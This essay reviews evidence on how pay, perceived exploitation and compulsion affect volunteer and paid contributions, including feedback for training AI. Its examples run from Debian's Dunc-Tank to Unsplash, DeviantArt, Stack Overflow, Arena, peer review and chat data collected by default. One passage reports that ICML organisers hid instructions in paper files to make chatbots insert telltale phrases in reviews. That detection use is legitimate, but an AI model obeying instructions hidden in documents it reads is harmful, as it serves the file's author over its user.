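The best-known dispute over unequal pay happened at Debian, a volunteer project that builds a free operating system. In September 2006, its leader, Anthony Towns, and other senior developers set up a fund called Dunc-Tank to help finish the next version, Etch, by 4 December. *Dunc-Tank To Help Meet Debian Etch Deadline* (2006) quotes Towns as saying that most developers worked on Debian in their spare time, so their work stopped whenever a job, a holiday or an illness took up that time. Dunc-Tank paid the two release managers, Steve Langasek and Andreas Barth, to work full time for a month each. Each received $6,000, according to Torus Kas's *Debian Delayed by Disenchanted Developers*.

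Critics feared that paying a few people would discourage the rest, and that outsiders would mistake Dunc-Tank for an official Debian body. A resolution to remove Towns for a conflict of interest failed. Opponents also set up a site called Dunc-Bank, where they proposed delaying the release by reporting bugs aggressively.

Etch missed its date, and in December eWeek's *Disgruntled Debian Developers Delay Etch* (2006) reported that developers had deliberately slowed down. The article relied on a blog post in which Barth wrote that "some people who used to do good work reduced their involvement drastically", but he hadn't said that they caused the delay. Byfield's *Dunc-Tank continues to make splash* reports that Barth later disputed eWeek's reading and blamed the usual critical bugs. By February, according to eWeek's *Where the Heck Is Etch?* (2007), Barth described both positive and negative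 effects and said he was happy with most developers' involvement.

Byfield quotes two other developers, one who denied that anyone had undermined the release and one who said several people had left Debian for reasons connected with Dunc-Tank. In a talk that month, *Debian etch* (2007), the Debian developer Martin Krafft listed discouraged volunteers and wasted discussion among the reasons for the delay. He also listed an unrealistic schedule, more than 100 serious bugs, and the lack of a usable kernel, the core of the operating system. The number of serious bugs had fallen sharply because of the paid managers, but Krafft couldn't separate Dunc-Tank's effect from everything else.

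There is reasonable evidence that a few Debian developers did less work after the payments began. Barth was well placed to notice, and as one of the two people paid, he had little reason to invent a drawback. The evidence that Debian as a whole got less done is weak, because the project had often missed deadlines before and none of these accounts measures how much work developers did before and after the payments.

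A loss of volunteer time large enough to matter could also have been hard to see. Debian had about 1,050 developers. Suppose 1,000 volunteers each give five hours a week, and a payment lets one release manager go from 10 hours to 40. The project gains 30 hours a week, but loses them if the volunteers cut back by an average of 0.6 per cent, or less than two minutes each. An hour of a release manager's time may be worth more than an hour of most other people's, so the project might still come out ahead, but the paid manager's output alone wouldn't show whether it had.

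Debian's members later accepted one form of paid work, in which the company Freexian pays developers to provide long-term support, keeping older versions of the system secure. Hertzog (2024), in a comment on *The things nobody wants to pay for*, says that donations to Debian itself still don't pay for developers' time. In the mailing-list thread *Re: paying people for Debian work* (2019), one developer argued that members accepted this largely because the money stayed entirely outside Debian. Another replied that Dunc-Tank had seemed to be outside Debian too, with some of the same people running it.

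That overlap may have been the real difficulty, since Debian's elected leader was helping to decide which volunteers got paid. Attitudes may also have softened over time, as some developers suggested in the debate that LWN's *Paying (some) Debian developers* (2019) describes. A feedback project that can afford to pay only some of its raters could let an outside organisation choose and employ them, and could give them the work volunteers tend to avoid.

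## Do people stop contributing when they feel exploited?

The Debian dispute was about paying some volunteers and not others. Contributors may also object when none of them is paid but a company makes money from their work. Perceived exploitation is a contributor's belief that others profit unfairly from the contribution or use it without consent.

It is hard to tell from records of what people did whether they stopped contributing because they felt exploited. Suppose a programmer who has answered strangers' questions online for years suddenly stops. She may resent that the site sold her answers to an AI company. She may not mind the sale but fear that an AI trained on such answers will take her job. Or she may have few readers left because people now ask chatbots instead. The site's records would look the same in all three cases, but a share of the money or a right to refuse might win her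 back only in the first.

### Photographers whose pictures trained AI

The most detailed evidence comes from Unsplash, a website where about 360,000 people share photographs, most of them free for anyone to use. In August 2020 the site released 25,000 nature pictures that anyone, including companies, could download in bulk to train AI. Unsplash did not pay the photographers or let them opt out, though they could delete their pictures or accounts.

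*AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared 8,298 contributors who had at least one picture in the set with 3,754 whose pictures met the same criteria but were left out. The selection of pictures was close to arbitrary, because Unsplash had asked its database for 25,000 nature pictures that its editors had featured, without specifying which to return first. A picture's age and popularity did not predict its place in the list. The only predictor was the image-recognition software's confidence that the picture showed nature, and it was a very weak one.

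For a year and a half before the release, the gap between the two groups' uploads stayed about the same. Afterwards, the included contributors' monthly uploads fell by about 1.1 pictures more than the comparison group's.

| Contributors | Monthly uploads before the release | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| All with pictures in the set | 2.9 | −1.1 (37%) |
| One picture in the set | 1.4 | −0.3 (22%) |
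| Several pictures in the set | 5.1 | −2.3 (45%) |

Few people left altogether. By May 2023, about 4.5 per cent of the included contributors no longer had any pictures on the site, compared with about 3.8 per cent of the others. (The paper's prose swaps these two rates.) The pictures in the set were slightly more likely than the comparison pictures to still be on the site, so contributors did not rush to withdraw them.

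The upload figures probably overstate the effect, because the main method compares falls in the number of pictures rather than percentage falls. The comparison group had uploaded only about 1.3 pictures a month beforehand, and uploads seem to have dropped steeply in both groups, perhaps because many people who were active in 2020 gradually lost interest. If everyone had halved their uploads for reasons unrelated to AI, contributors with several pictures in the AI dataset would have uploaded about 2.6 fewer a month, and the comparison group about 0.7 fewer. The difference of 1.9 would have looked like an effect of the dataset, and it is most of the 2.3 that the researchers found.

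Peukert and colleagues also ran a check comparing percentages, and report that their results broadly held up but that the check was sensitive to the heaviest uploaders. The evidence is more convincing for contributors who had just one picture in the set, because they had previously uploaded about as much as the comparison group. Their uploads fell by 22 per cent. The release probably discouraged people, but the typical effect may have been closer to a fifth than to the headline figure of two-fifths.

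Only about 4 per cent of Unsplash's contributors had pictures in the set, so Peukert and colleagues estimate that the release reduced uploads to the whole site by about 2 per cent. They calculate that releasing every picture on the same terms would have cut uploads by 39 per cent, assuming the other contributors reacted in the same way.

New uploads also became more like the pictures already on the site, mainly because the mix of contributors changed. Each person's pictures stayed much as before. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a 2026 summary with updated estimates, estimates that variety fell by around 4 per cent over three years. A feedback project could have a similar problem if the people who left over commercial use had different values from those who stayed.

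### Resentment or fear of AI?

Peukert and colleagues think economic interests drove the response. Contributors who advertised themselves as available for hire cut their uploads by about 0.9 pictures a month more than other included contributors. The effect grew from 34 per cent to 49 per cent after Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Included contributors were three times as likely as the comparison group to join Unsplash+, a later programme that pays photographers and forbids the use of their pictures to train AI.

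All of this is consistent with resentment as well as a fear of being replaced. Professionals know what a photograph can sell for, so they have more reason to feel cheated when they get nothing. Photographers learned from Stable Diffusion that AI could compete with them and that companies could build valuable products from other people's pictures. Unsplash+ offers both money and a say over AI training, so joining it could be a response to either concern.

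The timing is some evidence that photographers uploaded less out of resentment. Uploads fell two years before Stable Diffusion, when few photographers had much reason to expect AI to take their work. Holding back a few pictures would also have done little to protect anyone's income, because AI developers could train on millions of others. And Unsplash's normal licence already let companies use most pictures for free. Still, some professionals may have been using Unsplash to attract clients and decided it was no longer worth the effort.

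Two comparisons help narrow down the cause. Alongside the commercial set, Unsplash let approved researchers use all the pictures on the site for non-commercial work, and the comparison group's pictures were available only on these terms. Peukert and colleagues also found 1,084 contributors who posted on Instagram, which was not involved in either release. Contributors whose pictures were open only to non-commercial researchers showed the same pattern of uploads on both sites. Those with pictures in the commercial set uploaded less to Unsplash but posted on Instagram about as much as before.

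These results suggest that the included photographers hadn't lost interest in photography, and that research use alone didn't put people off. But anyone could download the commercial set with a click, while the research set required an application, so photographers might have objected to losing control of their pictures, whether or not anyone profited. The Instagram comparison also can't separate resentment from fear of AI, since a photographer worried about AI would have good reason to avoid the site that was supplying it. The researchers could see only each person's 20 latest Instagram posts, so they had to leave out many of the busiest users.

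Some photographers called the release exploitative in online discussions, and one described it as "just predatory". But as Esade points out, nobody asked the photographers in the study why they uploaded less. The study is good evidence that some people contribute less when a site offers their work for commercial AI training, but weaker evidence that they do so because they feel exploited.

### Artists and an AI image generator

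DeviantArt, a large website where artists show and sell their work, provoked a more public dispute when it launched an image generator called DreamUp on 11 November 2022. Artists learned that the site had made all their work available for AI training by default. They could opt out, and after two days of protest the site changed the default to exclude their work unless they opted in. Many still closed their accounts or stopped posting, and in January 2023 artists sued DeviantArt and two AI companies.

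*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 people who make crafts such as jewellery and dolls. No one in either group had labelled any of their work as made with AI. After DreamUp's launch, the digital artists published about 21 per cent fewer works a month than they would have if their output had followed the craft makers' (95 per cent confidence interval about 6 to 34 per cent). A simpler statistical method gave a 12 per cent fall, which could be due to chance. The true fall may be larger, because Lin collected the data months after the launch and missed artists who had already closed their accounts.

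Lin found no clear change in quality. For artists who also used Instagram, Lin measured quality by the likes and comments each work received there. If artists had started keeping their best work off DeviantArt, the pieces they posted only on Instagram should have become more popular relative to those they posted on both sites, but they didn't. Artists whose earlier work was downloaded most also didn't clearly cut back more than others.

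Loss of audience doesn't seem to explain the fall, because views per digital artwork held up about as well as views per craft work, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop of around a quarter. Digital artists also kept posting on Instagram at about the same rate as before, as the Unsplash photographers did.

Lin's comparison is better suited to detecting fear of AI than resentment. DeviantArt made craft makers' pictures available for training by default too, so they had the same reason as artists to feel exploited. Any resentment the two groups shared would cancel out of the comparison, leaving mainly the difference in how easily AI could imitate their work. But a general fear of AI should have affected Instagram as well, so artists' distrust of DeviantArt itself probably played some part.

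An earlier finding that Lin cites is also consistent with lasting distrust. Artists on another site, LOFTER, published 40 to 50 per cent fewer works after it introduced an image generator, and their output stayed low after the site removed it. But by then artists could see similar generators elsewhere online, so continuing fear of AI may also explain why their output stayed low.

DeviantArt also illustrates how growth in total output can hide a loss of contributors. About 11 per cent of the artists in Lin's full sample used AI, and those of them who were on the site before DreamUp arrived published over 50 per cent more works afterwards. Among the site's most popular artists, total output rose sharply even though those who didn't use AI published less.

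### Protest on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, licensed its content to AI companies after volunteers had spent more than a decade writing it. It announced deals with Google in early 2024 and with OpenAI that May. Some users responded to the OpenAI deal by deleting their most popular answers or replacing them with protest messages. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites press coverage of this as sabotage. Moderators restored the answers and suspended users who had changed them, in at least one case for a week.

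The protesters' motive is fairly clear because they stated it themselves. They also had little to gain personally, since their answers were already public under a licence they couldn't withdraw and had been copied all over the internet. But the protest involved old contributions rather than new ones, and there is no reliable count of how many people took part or how many of them stopped answering questions.

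Contributions to the site were also shrinking well before the deal. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites research finding that access to ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25 per cent within six months, compared with similar sites in places where few people could use ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the drop came about a year before the OpenAI deal. The obvious explanation is that programmers had a quicker way to get answers.

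In an example from the same paper, the creator of Tailwind, a popular tool for designing web pages, said that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023, although more people than ever were using the tool. AI systems were answering questions that had once brought people to the site.

Losing an audience doesn't affect every community equally. *Good Question!* (2026) cites a finding that Reddit's programming forums, where members have stronger social ties, had no comparable drop after ChatGPT's release. That finding predates Reddit's best-known AI deal, so it doesn't show that Reddit's users are indifferent to exploitation. Reddit agreed in 2024 to license its users' posts to Google for $60 million, according to press coverage cited in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026).

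Most people who rate AI answers never had an audience to lose, so they have one less reason to stop contributing. But they have more reason than most people to worry about being replaced, especially if they are experts teaching a model to do their own job.

### Arena's growth

Arena, a site where visitors vote on AI answers, might suggest that volunteers don't mind when others profit from their work. It began as a student project and became a company in April 2025. A month later, under its former name LMArena, it announced $100 million in funding and promised always to be a "neutral, open, community-driven space". That September it began selling AI developers detailed analysis of their models based on users' feedback. Developers also use the site to test models before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5 under the codename "summit", according to SiliconANGLE.

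Arena still doesn't pay its voters, although investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026. By October it had passed $100 million in annualised revenue, and a new funding round valued it at $3.1 billion, as HedgeCo reported in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

There is no public sign of a mass walkout, and participation in LMArena has grown along with its revenue. The company said in January that its community had grown more than 25-fold in a year (*Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*). Sacra reports that monthly visitors then rose from 5 million in January to 10 million in June. In October the company claimed tens of millions, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

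Voting seems to have slowed slightly while the number of visitors doubled. The company said in January that users had cast 50 million votes since the previous May, or about 6.7 million a month. Its all-time total in June was 82 million, so users can have added at most 32 million votes since January, or fewer than 6 million a month. If the company counted votes the same way both times, the average visitor must have been voting much less often.

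This doesn't mean voters felt exploited. Many newcomers may have wanted free access to the models, and some people may have moved to the site's newer features. But the overall numbers would look much the same if some of the early volunteers had quit in disgust. If 100,000 regular voters had each cast ten votes a month and a third of them had left when the project became a business, Arena would have lost about 330,000 votes a month, or roughly one in seventeen. A modest number of newcomers could have replaced those votes.

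Many voters may also be unaware that Arena makes money, and so have no reason to feel exploited by it. Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, said in an interview quoted in The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that many people don't realise the company earns anything and still think of it as something like an open-source project. Arena's growth so far may therefore be weak evidence of what would happen if they found out.

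Voters who object to Arena's business have few alternatives. Its only direct rival, Yupp, which rewarded users for their ratings, closed in March 2026. Objectors who still want to compare the leading models for free may keep using Arena but stop voting.

Arena could use its own records to check how many of the people who were voting before April 2025 still vote, and how often. It could also tell a randomly chosen group of voters how it makes money and compare their later votes with everyone else's. Whether people keep voting matters for alignment as well as for Arena's business, because in October Arena added a ranking of how well models' behaviour matches what people want. The ranking covers problems such as taking actions the user didn't ask for and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

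### When paid workers feel cheated

Paid workers can feel exploited too, and researchers have tested their reactions to unfair pay more directly than they have tested volunteers' reactions. For *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (2013), the economists Sebastian Kube, Michel André Maréchal and Clemens Puppe hired students to enter a library's books into a database. The students expected about €15 an hour, but when they arrived, the researchers told some of them they would get €10 and others €20.

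The students whose pay was cut entered over 20 per cent fewer books than those who got the expected wage, and they didn't catch up as the day went on. Those who got a raise entered no more than the expected-wage group. Because everyone received a fixed hourly wage, students could work slowly without losing pay, and doing so let them get back at an employer who had let them down. The result suggests that a feedback company may lose more by paying raters less than they expect than it gains by paying them more.

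Unfair treatment can also make people less honest. Jerald Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990) compares three factories owned by one company, two of which temporarily cut pay by 15 per cent. Theft rose in those two but not in the third. It rose less where managers explained the cut fully and showed regret than where they explained it briefly. With only three factories, other differences between them could have contributed, but theft fell again once normal pay returned, which makes the pay cut a likely cause.

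The experiment closest to AI feedback took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks, including labelling data for AI. Daniel Chen and John Horton (2016), in *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?*, offered workers less for further tasks than they had been earning. Workers often quit, but fewer did so if the researchers gave a reasonable-sounding justification for the cut. Chen and Horton also found some evidence that an unreasonable justification led to poorer work.

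Explanations mattered in both studies, even though they didn't change anyone's earnings. A sense of unfairness explains this more easily than money alone. A project that has to change its terms could reduce the damage by giving contributors a good reason for the change.

In September 2025 WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rated answers from Google's AI products, had dismissed more than 200 people during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some of the raters had been trying to organise a union, and two filed complaints with the US labour board claiming that the company had dismissed them unfairly. In Kenya, data workers have formed the Data Labelers Association to campaign for better pay and support. The firms that supply such work have meanwhile grown quickly, and workers can easily compare the firms' revenue with their own hourly pay. Mercor's annualised revenue passed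 $1 billion early in 2026, The Next Web reports, and Handshake's had nearly reached that level by April.

No published study seems to have measured whether these disputes made the resulting labels worse. Outside researchers would find this hard to measure, because only the companies have the labels, the pay records and the dates of each change. Even with those records, researchers would need to separate the effect of resentment from the effects of the conditions that cause it. For example, some of the people rating Google's AI complained in 2025 of tight time limits, and a rater with too little time will make more mistakes whether or not they feel exploited. Fear could also improve the labels, since people who expect to be dismissed may check their work more carefully.

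## What happens when contributing is compulsory or the default?

Compulsion usually increases participation while it lasts. Some participants resent it and give less than they would have given freely, though in experiments with real money this loss has usually been smaller than the gain. Compelling people to be careful is harder. For example, machine-learning conferences that require authors to review one another's papers have received thousands of reviews that chatbots appear to have written.

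Compulsion comes in degrees, depending on what a person loses by refusing.

| Form | Example | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Default | A chatbot company trains on users' chats unless they switch this off | Finding the setting |
| Condition of use | A website makes visitors label pictures before they can enter | No access |
| Duty of membership | A conference makes authors review other people's papers | The authors' own papers may be rejected |
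| Employer's order | A company records its staff at work to train AI | Discipline or dismissal |
| Legal mandate | A state makes pupils do community service | No diploma |

A default is the weakest form of compulsion because anyone can opt out. But not opting out doesn't show that someone is willing to contribute, just as it doesn't under presumed consent for organ donation.

### The cost of imposing a minimum

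The best-known experiment on control is a two-player game in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). One player, the agent, starts with 120 points, which are worth real money, and can give some to the other player, the principal, who receives two points for each one given. A selfish agent would give nothing. Before the agent decides, however, the principal can impose a minimum gift. Each agent chose how much to give if left free and how much to give if the principal imposed the minimum.

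| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift when left free | Average gift under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom, which fits the theory of lost autonomy.

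The highest minimum did the least harm because it forced selfish agents to give the most. Suppose one agent would freely give 40 points and another would give none. Under a minimum of 10, the first takes offence and gives only 20, while the second gives 10, so the total falls from 40 to 30. Under a minimum of 20, both give 20 and the total returns to 40. A weak requirement can therefore be worse than a strong one or none.

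The effect was smaller in later tests. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 people. Control again made some agents give less, but the loss was usually smaller than what the principal gained by forcing selfish agents to give something.

The researchers also asked people how hard they would work in imaginary jobs with and without close control. The answers showed a large loss of motivation under control, much as in the original study. To find out why the game and the questionnaire disagreed, the researchers ran the game with another 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. With no money at stake, the harm from control clearly outweighed the benefit.

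A project that surveys its volunteers about a planned requirement could therefore overestimate how many would put in less effort, since people lose nothing by expressing annoyance in a survey. But unpaid feedback is like the flat-fee game in that a volunteer who rates carelessly out of annoyance loses no money.

The harm also depends on who has to follow the rule. In a later version of the game, the harm disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. A rule for everyone in a community may therefore cause less offence than one that organisers impose only on volunteers.

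### Trust in whoever gives the order

The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a much larger test of attitudes to compulsion. In *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, Schmelz (2020) surveyed 4,799 Germans in the spring of 2020 about five measures, including masks, vaccination and a phone app to warn people of possible infections. Respondents rated how willing they would be to follow each measure, first if the government only recommended it and then if the government required it and checked compliance.

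Average agreement was about the same with or without enforcement for masks and travel limits, and lower under enforcement for the other three measures. There was good reason to expect more agreement under enforcement, because many people are conditional cooperators, who will do their share as long as others do theirs. Enforcement reassures them that others will have to.

The app provoked the strongest reaction. Of those surveyed, 40 per cent agreed less with using it if the government made it compulsory, and 12 per cent agreed more. The app was also the measure most like AI data collection, since it would have used data on people's movements and contacts.

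Later surveys by the same research group found similar gaps.

| What people would do | Agreed if voluntary | Agreed if enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tracing app (spring 2020) | 51% | 29% |
| Get vaccinated (autumn 2020) | About two-thirds | 42% |
| Keep the living room at 21°C or below, for the climate | 63% | 25% |

People who distrusted the government objected more to enforcement of each of the five Covid measures. But people who trusted others in general also objected more to enforcement. Schmelz suggests that this second group believed others would do the right thing anyway and saw enforcement as an insult. If so, volunteers in a close-knit project could react badly to an order even from organisers they like.

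Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, surveyed 2,653 of the same people again that autumn. The share who fully agreed to be vaccinated under a mandate fell from 44 to 28 per cent, although daily infections rose fifteenfold. Agreement with voluntary vaccination hardly changed, so people hadn't turned against the vaccine itself.

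Support for enforced vaccination fell most among people who had lost trust in public institutions. Because the researchers followed the same individuals over time, lasting differences between trusting and distrustful people can't explain this pattern. But trust stayed high on average, so its loss doesn't explain most of the fall, and something else must have turned so many people against a mandate at once.

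Timing also seems to matter. In Schmelz and Bowles (2022), *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, only 3.3 per cent of 2,018 people opposed voluntary vaccination in all three rounds of the survey, while 16.5 per cent opposed mandatory vaccination every time. Three-quarters of the second group had been willing to get vaccinated voluntarily at some point, and an early mandate could have turned them into firm opponents. By the summer of 2021, most willing people had come forward, and judging by the survey, a mandate would have pushed about as many undecided people towards vaccination as away from it. A feedback project that needs to make contributing compulsory might likewise do less damage if it asks for volunteers first.

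People's beliefs about whether a measure works also affect how they respond to it. *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) reports a survey of 3,306 Germans, who objected less to most enforced measures if they thought the measures were effective. Among those convinced that masks and travel limits worked, enforcement increased agreement (crowding in). But people objected to rules about room temperature and meat just as much whether or not they thought them effective, perhaps because these rules affect people's homes and bodies. More altruistic people, who had more goodwill to lose, also objected more strongly to enforcement.

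These surveys measure attitudes, and people who dislike a rule often follow it. The answers about voluntary use proved accurate. In the survey, 36 per cent of people fully agreed to use the app if it was voluntary, and about 37 per cent of those with a suitable phone had downloaded it within six weeks of release. But Germany never made the app compulsory, so nobody could check the answers about compulsory use this way. Hypothetical questions exaggerated the harm in the control experiments, so the true loss from enforcement would probably have been smaller than the surveys suggest.

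### Does compulsory volunteering create volunteers?

Schools that require community service provide evidence about what people do after a requirement ends. Supporters hope that pupils will acquire the habit of volunteering, but the theory of lost autonomy predicts that they will volunteer less once they are free to choose.

*The Effects of "Mandatory Volunteerism" on Intentions to Volunteer* (Stukas, Snyder and Clary, 1999) reports two studies. The first followed college students who had to volunteer to graduate. Students with more volunteering experience generally planned to do more of it in future, but not if they felt strongly that others were controlling them. In the second study, the researchers required some students to serve and gave others a choice. Among students who had said they were unlikely to volunteer freely, those required to serve had weaker intentions to volunteer later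 than those given a choice. The requirement made little difference to students already inclined to volunteer.

Pupils can easily state an intention without acting on it, so studies of what they went on to do are more useful. In 1992 Maryland became the first US state to require community service for graduation from public high schools. Helms (2013), in *Involuntary volunteering*, found that the rule increased volunteering among pupils in eighth grade, who are about 13, and probably reduced it in twelfth grade, the final year. Many pupils seem to have completed their required hours early and then stopped volunteering, much as some blood donors give earlier than they otherwise would to get a gift card. Measuring only the younger pupils would have made the rule look like a success.

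Ontario introduced a similar rule in 1999, requiring 40 hours of service. In *Does 'compulsory volunteering' affect subsequent behavior?*, Yang (2017) reports that pupils volunteered more while at school but less after leaving than they would otherwise have been expected to. People not covered by the rule also volunteered less. Charities may have filled their limited places with pupils, and those not covered may also have felt less needed.

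Ontario shortened high school from five years to four when it introduced the service requirement, so two cohorts graduated together in 2003, and only one had been required to do service. Henderson, Brown and colleagues (2007) surveyed 1,768 first-year university students from these cohorts and found that service seemed to benefit their skills and sense of civic duty whether or not they had chosen it. But university students are more likely than most young people to volunteer, so the survey is weak evidence about reluctant pupils.

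South Korea went furthest, requiring every middle and high school pupil to do 20 hours of service a year from 1996. The share of adolescents who volunteered rose from about 14 per cent to 87 per cent by 2000. Much of this volunteering probably depended on the requirement. When schools suspended the requirement during the pandemic, youth volunteering dropped sharply, according to *Changes in Volunteering Landscape in South Korea During COVID-19*, which used 4.7 million volunteering records. The pandemic itself must also have kept some young people at home.

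Lee and Cnaan (2025) looked for lasting effects in *Mandatory Community Service and Civic Engagement*. They used a 2019 national survey to compare Koreans born just before 1978, who had left school before the rule began, with those born just after. They found no clear effect on adult volunteering overall. Among people without a college education, the rule seemed to raise the share who volunteered by about 7 percentage points, from about 9 per cent. Among college graduates, the estimated effect was a fall of about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

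The gain among less-educated people, whose volunteering nearly doubled, is surprisingly large for so little service so long ago. Pupils born in 1978 had to do only about 20 hours, because they were in their last year of school when the rule began, and they were about 41 when they answered the survey. The researchers also had no record of which pupils had been reluctant, so they divided people by the education they eventually completed.

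The studies differ on whom compulsion puts off. It discouraged reluctant students in the American experiment, but in the German surveys altruistic people objected most strongly, and in Korea it may have helped those who had the fewest chances to volunteer. The results may differ partly because some people dislike being compelled at first but later value the experience. A feedback project can't safely assume that a requirement would leave its keenest volunteers unaffected or win over everyone else.

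### Paying and pressing reviewers

Peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, is the best-documented kind of evaluation work. It takes expertise and several hours, and most reviewers do it unpaid. Editors can also judge how good a review is, so researchers can study the quality of reviews as well as the quantity.

In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) randomly divided 1,500 reviewers at an economics journal into four groups. One group had six weeks to submit a report and another had four. A third had four weeks and received $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish how long each reviewer took.

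Shortening the deadline by two weeks cut the median review time by about 12 days, although the journal did not punish lateness. A $100 payment cut it by about another eight days. Publishing review times had a smaller effect, but it worked especially well on tenured professors, who responded less to money and deadlines. None of the treatments noticeably changed the quality of reports or how many people agreed to review.

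The trial also looked for two hidden harms. Reviewers' review times for other journals hardly changed, which suggests that they didn't speed up by neglecting those journals. Once the payments ended, the reviewers who had been paid were no slower than those who had only had the four-week deadline. This is good evidence against crowding out, at least when the payment rewards speed and people already do the work out of professional duty.

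The medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* later tested a larger payment. For six months in 2023 and 2024, it alternated every two weeks between offering reviewers $250 for a completed review and offering nothing. CSPaper's *Would You Review More Papers for $250?* reports that 52.7 per cent of those offered money agreed to review, compared with 47.8 per cent of those offered nothing, and that 49.8 per cent completed a review, compared with 42.2 per cent. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025) reports that editors saw no difference in quality, though they assessed only 205 of the 333 reviews.

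Part of the gain came from a higher completion rate. About 94 per cent of those who accepted the paid invitation completed the review, compared with 88 per cent of those who accepted the unpaid one. But the journal also had to pay people who would have reviewed for free. For every 100 invitations, it would pay roughly $12,500 for about 50 reviews and gain between seven and eight extra ones, which works out at more than $1,600 for each additional review.

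The journal *Biology Open* has reported a much larger effect. It paid £220 for each review that was on time and that the editor considered good enough. Journal Metrics (2026) reports that 67 per cent of invited reviewers accepted under the paid system, compared with 23 per cent under the ordinary one, and that the average time to a first decision fell from 37.7 working days to 5.5. The payment came with strict conditions on speed and quality, so money alone may not account for the improvement.

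### Compulsory reviewing in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at large conferences, where the number of papers has grown faster than the supply of willing reviewers. Someone who submits a paper and reviews none leaves the work to others. Several conferences have therefore made reviewing a condition of submitting.

CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, required authors to review for its 2025 meeting if asked, and warned that it could reject the papers of anyone who reviewed irresponsibly. It rejected 19 of about 13,000 submissions on these grounds. The small number could mean that the threat worked, or that organisers acted only on the worst cases.

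A penalty can make people submit a review, but it does less to make them read the paper. ICLR, another leading conference, required authors who submitted papers to its 2026 meeting to provide a reviewer from among themselves. Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting machine-written text, examined about 76,000 of the meeting's reviews and judged that AI had written 21 per cent of them in full. The conference let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so such a review did not necessarily break the rules, but a reviewer who left the whole job to a chatbot did not give the conference a human judgement.

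The organisers of ICML, a third conference, tried to catch reviewers at its 2026 meeting who used AI after agreeing not to. They hid instructions in the papers' files telling any chatbot to include certain phrases in its review. They announced that they had caught 506 reviewers, who had submitted 795 reviews containing the phrases, about 1 per cent of all reviews. They rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers. This method could catch only people who gave the file to a chatbot and didn't notice the odd phrases, so the true number was probably higher.

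These figures show that many reviewers took shortcuts and some broke a promise, but not that compulsion was the reason. The OpenAssistant project found that volunteers use chatbots too, and chatbots became much better at reviewing during the same period. Organisers could learn more by comparing authors compelled to review with experienced volunteers who reviewed similar papers. They would need to allow for experience, because the new rules brought in many first-time reviewers.

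Strict penalties may also reassure conscientious reviewers that others are doing their share. A conference could then lose some goodwill among people who resent the duty to review but gain some among those who are willing to contribute if others do. The duty may also seem fairer than one imposed on only a few people, since it falls on everyone who submits a paper.

### Chats collected by default

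Contributing by default, the mildest form of compulsion, is now very common in AI training. In 2025 OpenAI's terms for personal ChatGPT accounts allowed it to train on users' conversations unless they switched this off. OpenAI excluded its business products by default. Anthropic introduced a similar arrangement for personal accounts that August. It asked existing users to choose, but showed them a switch already set to allow training. Users who left it on also agreed to let Anthropic keep their chats for up to five years instead of 30 days.

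Collecting conversations by default produces far more data than asking for volunteers would, but most of it isn't feedback in the usual sense. Some users give a useful judgement without meaning to, for example by writing "that's wrong, try again". When a user leaves without comment, developers have to guess whether the user was satisfied, annoyed or out of time, and a wrong guess adds an error to the data.

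Opt-outs can also make the data less representative of users. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users discuss confidential legal or medical work, and half of them opt out, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. The company then collects chats from 50 of the first group and 855 of the second. The professionals' share falls from 10 per cent to about 5.5 per cent, and the model may improve more slowly at legal and medical work. People who stay in may avoid sensitive subjects. These effects are plausible, but outsiders can't measure them without the companies' records.

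Defaults can affect deliberate feedback too. OpenAI has told users who opt out that if they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, it may still use the whole conversation for training. Someone who wants to keep a conversation private therefore has a reason not to rate an answer, even if they would otherwise do so gladly. Letting people submit a rating without the conversation would remove that reason, though the rating would be less useful to developers.

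### Labels as the price of entry

The clearest success of compelled labelling is reCAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. It originally asked visitors to type two distorted words. The system already knew one of them. Text-recognition software had failed to read the other, which came from a scanned book or newspaper. Visitors didn't know which was which, so they had to try to read both.

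If a visitor typed the known word correctly, the system counted the other answer as a vote. Each human answer was worth one vote and each guess by the software half a vote. An answer needed two and a half votes, so two people and one program that agreed were enough. Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who created the system, reported in *Science* in 2008 that it read 99.1 per cent of words correctly in a test on old newspaper articles, compared with 83.5 per cent for ordinary software. In the system's first year, people deciphered more than 440 million words.

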